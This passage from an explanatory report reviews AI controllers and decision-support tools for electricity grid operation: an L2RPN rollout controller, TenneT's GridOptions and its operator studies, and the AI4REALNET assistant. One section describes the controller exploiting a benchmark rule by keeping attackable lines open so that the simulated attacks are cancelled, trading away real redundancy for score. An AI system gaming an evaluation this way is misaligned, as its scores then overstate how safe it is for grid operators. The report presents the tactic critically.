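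As of early December 2026, neither an official ranking nor the methods of the other leading teams are public. The Amsterdam team of Krame Kadurha and colleagues reports that its entry scored 72.93 in the validation phase, among the top five on the leaderboard. Of those five, it had the second-best ratio of score to computing time. The entry with the best ratio scored lower, so the Amsterdam entry must have placed between first and fourth in that phase.

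### A controller that simulates before it acts

The Amsterdam controller chooses its actions with a method called rollout rather than a trained network. It lists candidate actions, simulates the next ten minutes after each one, and takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

How much the controller does depends on how heavily the lines are loaded. While every line is at or below 90% of its limit, it restores curtailed renewable output and moves generators back towards their cheapest schedule. As loadings rise, it considers changes to generation and storage. If it forecasts that, without action, a line would reach 130% of its limit or more within ten minutes, it starts a full search.

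Many of the topology candidates come from a library of 907 busbar arrangements at 40 substations. The team built it in advance by simulating arrangements on stressed grid states and keeping those that helped. The controller generates more arrangements as it runs by moving one to three elements to the second busbar at substations near the congestion or at major hubs. It also considers opening up to three lines.

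For generators, renewables and storage, the controller solves a convex optimisation problem, a type for which a solver can reliably find the best answer. The problem uses factors that give the change in a line's flow for each megawatt added at a given point. In the two-line example from the start of this report, the factor for line 1 is 2/3, so supplying 30 MW from B's side instead of A's would lower that line's flow by 20 MW. The problem starts from the observed flows and uses the DC approximation only to calculate how they change, which limits the error. Its weights favour redispatch and storage over curtailment.

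The controller then simulates each candidate with the full AC equations, applying the action once and doing nothing afterwards. It gives each candidate a score, where lower is better. A line below its limit adds −(1 − ρ)² to the score, where ρ is the line's loading as a fraction of its limit. An overloaded line adds 200·(ρ − 1)², rising to four times that as it approaches a trip. A line at 90% therefore adds −0.01, and one at 110% adds between 2 and 8. Curtailment also raises the score, as does redispatch when the grid is calm.

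The search starts with the best single action and adds the best actions from other regions if they lower the predicted cost further. When a line is already overloaded and the chosen action would not keep the grid running for 40 simulated minutes, the controller looks for one that would keep it running longer.

In the final test, the agent completed 189 of 208 scenarios and scored 64.39. In the validation phase, it had completed fewer scenarios, 184, but scored higher, and the team has not found out why. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five minutes between steps.

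Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the components' effects by switching them off one at a time and rerunning 764 scenarios on their own computers. The table lists the six components with a statistically detectable effect, followed by three simple controllers for comparison.

| Version | Scenarios completed (of 764) |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without RTE's dispatch optimiser | 631 |
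| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without the team's own dispatch program | 682 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Without preparation for scheduled outages | 689 |
| Without arrangements generated on the spot | 689 |
| Do nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 |
| RTE's dispatch optimiser alone | 70 |

RTE's open-source optimiser uses the DC approximation. On its own it did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it led to redispatch that the generators could not deliver. It was the most valuable component of the controller, where a simulation checks each proposal first.

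The team also tried machine learning for three tasks. A network that proposed extra actions improved the score by less than the test could detect. The best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written cost formula. A network that chose actions directly, without simulation, performed worse after training than before. The team had also trained simple classifiers to predict which candidates would survive a line failure over the next 40 to 200 steps. Given one candidate that survived and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the survivor higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

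Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit this finding to the models, input features and training labels they tested. They also added the learned parts to a controller that already simulated its options, which left less room for improvement. Huawei's search program, which used no learning, came close to the winner in 2020 under similar conditions. Neither result rules out a better-trained network finding useful actions outside the library.

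### Keeping lines open to avoid attacks

One of the six useful components works only because of a rule in the benchmark. The opponent cancels an attack if any attackable line in the target region is out of service when the attack is due. The controller therefore keeps one attackable line disconnected in each of the three regions. The team chose in advance the lines whose loss would strain the rest of the grid least.

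Across the 764 local scenarios, the full controller faced 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios. When the team stopped it from opening the lines, it faced 2,378 attacks and completed 679. The controller completed 60 scenarios only when it could open the lines, but it completed 33 others only when it could not.

The drop of 27 completions probably understates how much the controller depends on the rule. In the comparison run, the controller still did not reconnect a line if it was the only attackable line out of service in its region and the grid was not overloaded. After one successful attack, it could therefore leave the line open and block the next attack. The 2,378 attacks amount to about three per week-long scenario, or roughly one per region, while the nominal schedule would give about sixteen per scenario. The team did not publish a run with both parts of the trick switched off, so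 it is unclear how well the controller would perform under the full schedule.

The same rule explains why the agent that only reconnected lines did worse than the one that did nothing. Each reconnection exposed a region to attack again, so this agent faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the do-nothing agent. Prompt reconnection had been standard among L2RPN entrants since 2020, and it is normally sensible because it restores capacity.

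On a real grid, a storm can still hit a region where a line is already out. Opening a line removes a spare path for the power and can make the next failure more dangerous. In the two-line example, keeping line 2 open would leave substation B dependent on line 1, so a single fault on that line would black it out. The opponent was supposed to push agents towards N-1 security, but here it rewarded them for giving some of it up.

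Krame Kadurha and colleagues attribute the reduction in attacks to the benchmark rule and warn that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. They note that they tested only one grid under one attack protocol, and propose replacing the fixed protocol with attackers that adapt their timing and targets to the controller.

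## Tools for operators: GridOptions at TenneT and the project's assistant

GridOptions, the tool that TenneT put into its control room, prepares switching plans for the next day, and an operator decides whether to use one. The agents described so far instead act on a simulated grid every five minutes without human approval. TenneT developed GridOptions in its own Control Room of the Future programme and later evaluated it within AI4REALNET. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TenneT, TU Delft and Artelys, describes the first version. Artelys also entered the 2023 Paris-region challenge.

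### From a forecast to a list of plans

The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Every evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would be safe. At that point they can wait about an hour for advice.

A plan sets the grid's topology for every time step of the day. The only remedial action it can use is rearranging substations, with at most three busbar couplers open at once. A coupler is the breaker that joins two busbars, so opening it splits the substation. The tool optimizes plans for five objectives: low line loading with everything in service, low line loading after any single failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and small changes between consecutive topologies.

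1. **Screening.** The program calculates the flows for every permitted topology and time step, with and without each possible failure, using the fast DC approximation. It first discards topologies that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines or transformers, or that could break the grid apart after one failure. The split in the two-line example would fail both tests.
2. **Filtering.** The program keeps topologies that stay within limits for many hours in a row. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then repeatedly fills the time step that has the fewest choices.
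3. **Finding paths.** Each remaining topology at each time step becomes a point in a network. Moving from one point to the next has a cost, which is a weighted sum of the objectives. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the cheapest route through the day. The program repeats this with many random sets of weights, and adds plans that keep one topology all day.
4. **Selecting.** The program groups the plans by the substations they use. From each group it keeps the best plan for each objective, the best on average and a few with little switching. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
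5. **Checking.** PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations, recalculates these plans with the full AC equations.
6. **Display.** A dashboard lists the plans with their highest loading in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Operators can then open the detailed flows and a drawing of each switch.

The weights in step 3 matter because the objectives conflict. Suppose a split would lower the highest loading in one busy hour from 95% to 80%, but needs two moments of switching, one to open the coupler and one to close it. If each percentage point counts as 1 and each moment of switching as 5, the split takes 15 off the total for loading and adds 10 for switching, so the route with the lowest total includes it. If each moment of switching counts as 10, the split adds 20 for switching, and the route with the lowest total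 leaves it out.

This version is a search and optimisation program, with no neural network and no RL agent trained in Grid2Op. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

### What TenneT put into use

The first deployment ran only the last two steps each day, because the full calculation could keep operators waiting too long and a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have given them too much to study. TenneT ran the first four steps offline on historical days, reviewed the results with operators and fixed a shortlist of plans, which it could update about once a month. Each day, the tool checked this shortlist against the new forecast. The L2RPN winners succeeded in a similar way, with a good shortlist and an accurate simulator, but here a person makes the choice.

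Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A line at 115% of its limit would drop to between 92% and 104%, so a cut of that size would remove some overloads and only reduce others. On one example day, with all couplers closed, a failure during many of the hours would have overloaded the grid. Switching two substations in the morning solved the problem for all but one time step.

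Those results compare the tool with doing nothing, but TenneT's operators already had their own switching plans. The paper describes the tool's plans as a significant improvement on these too, but it gives no figures and leaves a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article. It also does not estimate the redispatch costs that TenneT avoided. It is therefore still unclear how much the tool adds to existing practice.

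### Why the tool offers several plans

An operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. Some operators may accept a bad recommendation without checking it (over-reliance), and others may reject a good one because they cannot see the reasons for it (under-reliance). GridOptions follows evaluative AI, an approach in which software presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the judgement to the user. Operators can also consider information that arrived after the calculation. They prefer to keep all couplers closed when that is safe, so the dashboard shows this default plan alongside the alternatives.

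*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied how operators worked with the tool. Its eight users, all senior operators, took part one at a time in the control room. Each completed 11 small tasks and a questionnaire about trust. Three of them then did a few freer tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first round and one who had done less well.

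| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators made no mistakes, two needed help only with the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought they could be useful.

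Three people reporting zero workload in calm exercises is weak evidence about the workload on a difficult evening. More importantly, the researchers acknowledge that no task included a poor recommendation, so the study could not show whether comparing several plans helps operators notice a bad one. The claim that such comparison reduces over-reliance still rests on reasoning about the tool's design. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switches because they already knew them. This is reasonable with familiar plans, but a test with a deliberate error in the drawing would show how safe it is.

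### Finding every best trade-off

Because GridOptions samples its weights at random, it can miss good plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every best trade-off within set limits on switching and open couplers. A trade-off counts as best if no other plan improves on one objective without doing worse on another. The four objectives are the highest loading after any single failure, the largest number of open couplers, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the reference topology, in which all couplers are closed.

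Trying every sequence is impossible because roughly 20,000 to 39,000 topologies are available each hour, which allows more than 10^100 sequences in a day. The method instead divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours, each with a single topology. There are only 33,649 ways to divide 24 hours into six blocks, which means five topology changes.

For each block, the program picks the topology with the lowest peak hourly loading. If one topology gives loadings of 90% and 105% in a two-hour block and another gives 98% and 97%, it picks the second. The choice in one block does not affect the loading in another, so the program does not have to test combinations of topologies across blocks. It repeats this for each limit on open couplers and for each choice of blocks that use the reference topology.

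Groeneveld and colleagues tested the method on one very congested day from TenneT's records. With all couplers closed, the highest loading after a failure would have been between 100% and 144% in every hour. In under three minutes, the program found 83 distinct trade-offs, achievable with about 164 million different plans. One trade-off kept the highest loading to about 80%, with five changes and up to three open couplers. Others stayed below 100% with only one change, or with at most two open couplers. Every plan that stayed below 100% used split substations all day, so operators could not have used their preferred topology for even an hour without risking an overload after a failure.

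The team also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters plans and keeps the better ones. After 30 minutes, its best version had found 9 of the 83 trade-offs and no plan below 100%. An operator who relied on it might have paid for redispatch that switching could have avoided.

The three minutes do not include the DC screening of about 250,000 topologies, which takes substantial computing time. The method treats the forecast as exact, and the team did not check its plans with AC calculations or compare them with those from GridOptions. The method cannot yet minimise the number of couplers that operators must switch at each change, because that number depends on two neighbouring blocks at once. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training an imitation learning agent on the method's results to produce similar plans in near real time.

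### What operators refuse, and what they cannot yet ask

Operators may reject a plan even if it has no overloads. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed topologies to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The team, from the grid company Elia Group, TenneT and a German research centre, turned the answers into a list of constraints. A topology must not relieve one line by overloading another, must require little switching, and must keep voltages and voltage angles within safe ranges. Operators also have to coordinate it with neighbouring grids. The DC approximation cannot check voltage levels, so GridOptions calculates them only in its final AC check, after it has chosen the plans.

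Operators also cannot tell GridOptions what they want. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that operators cannot enter their own plan to compare with the tool's, and that the tool does not show how uncertain its results are. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to operators think aloud in TenneT's control room and designed an interface for two-way exchange between operators and the tool. When forecasts differ the day before, operators could test whether a plan made for one forecast also works for another. During the day, they could fix the switches they agree with and let the program optimise the rest. After a sudden failure, they could limit the search to one region and five minutes. Koster and colleagues present a prototype but no test of it.

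### The project's assistant

AI4REALNET is also building an assistant for real-time operation. Its interface, InteractiveAI, comes from an earlier French project called CAB, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). IRT SystemX, a research institute near Paris, developed it with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. The interface uses hypervision, which means gathering information from many screens and alarms into one view organised around the operator's tasks. Bessa shows a live view of the grid, a timeline, notifications about risks, and suggestions the operator can adopt.

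*Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CAB team designed the assistant in workshops with operators. In RTE's example, a line is about to overload. The assistant offers remedies only when the operator asks, and the operator can choose one or propose a different one. The design also included a module that estimates the operator's mental workload from physiological signals. When the paper was written in 2024, the team had defined twelve situations in which the assistant might help but had worked out only one, the handling of a single event. The team had not yet evaluated the final prototype with users.

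The assistant also needs to warn operators when its own agent is likely to fail. The alarm score in the 2021 competition was meant to encourage such warnings. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 failures of three agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition and sorted them into five types. It then trained models to predict from the state of the grid whether it would survive or fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The models were 87% accurate at detecting whether a failure was imminent.

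That figure does not show how often an operator would get a false alarm. If a model were wrong about 13% of safe states, a week of 2,016 steps without a failure would produce about 262 false alarms, or one every 38 minutes. The real rate depends on which states the model checks and the confidence threshold for raising an alarm. A warning five minutes ahead would also come too late for a power plant that needs seven minutes to change its output.

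### Testing the assistant

The project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across its three sectors, according to CORDIS. The plan covers technical qualities such as reliability and uses InteractiveAI to measure operators' trust and workload. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns.

Part of the plan is to disturb an agent with programs that imitate failures and cyberattacks. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tries this on the 14-substation grid. Under one random disturbance, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did undisturbed. Under another type of disturbance, its reward per action rose to more than 120% of the normal level, which the paper counts as a sign of resilience. But reward per action can also rise because an agent acts less often, so it is hard to interpret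 alone.

As of early December 2026, no results from 2026 tests of the assistant with grid operators are public. The evidence on how operators work with the project's tools still comes mainly from the eight GridOptions users at TenneT.

AINETUS, an open-source package, combines the project's electricity tools. It includes InteractiveAI, several RL agents, failure prediction, uncertainty estimates and a neural network that approximates power flows. Bessa does not list GridOptions among the components. LF Energy has hosted the package since 2026, and its project page lists AINETUS at the "sandbox" stage, the foundation's earliest. In February 2026, Bessa presented a schedule for integrating the components on a computer at RTE in April, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027.

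None of these sources shows that RTE's operators use the assistant in their daily work. IRT SystemX reports a technology transfer to RTE but does not say what RTE does with the software. Dang writes in a developer's blog post, *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, that La Javaness is turning its entry in the 2023 Paris-region challenge into a separate assistant, which learns from operators' past decisions and suggests three actions. The post does not show that any control room uses it.

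### Topology tools at other grid operators

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe GridOptions as "one of the first" tools of its kind, a safer claim because other operators also have programs that search for topologies. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) surveyed them in late 2025. Its report, *Network Topology Optimisation*, counts 13 TSOs with partly developed tools in operation and says that one in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs. The usual method is a DC search followed by an AC check, as in GridOptions. Only a handful of TSOs have begun to introduce machine learning.

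In most cases, a support team runs the program and passes its advice to the control room. NESO found no mature tool that was fully connected to a TSO's other systems, and judged the interfaces too basic for operators.

TenneT has since sped up the calculations that such tools need. The ReFlow platform, which went into production in March 2026, runs standard security analyses at least ten times as fast as the previous system, according to LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale*. TenneT is also developing Nexus, an interface that will give operators a single view of security and congestion. LF Energy mentions "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion, but does not say what it is or whether it is part of GridOptions.
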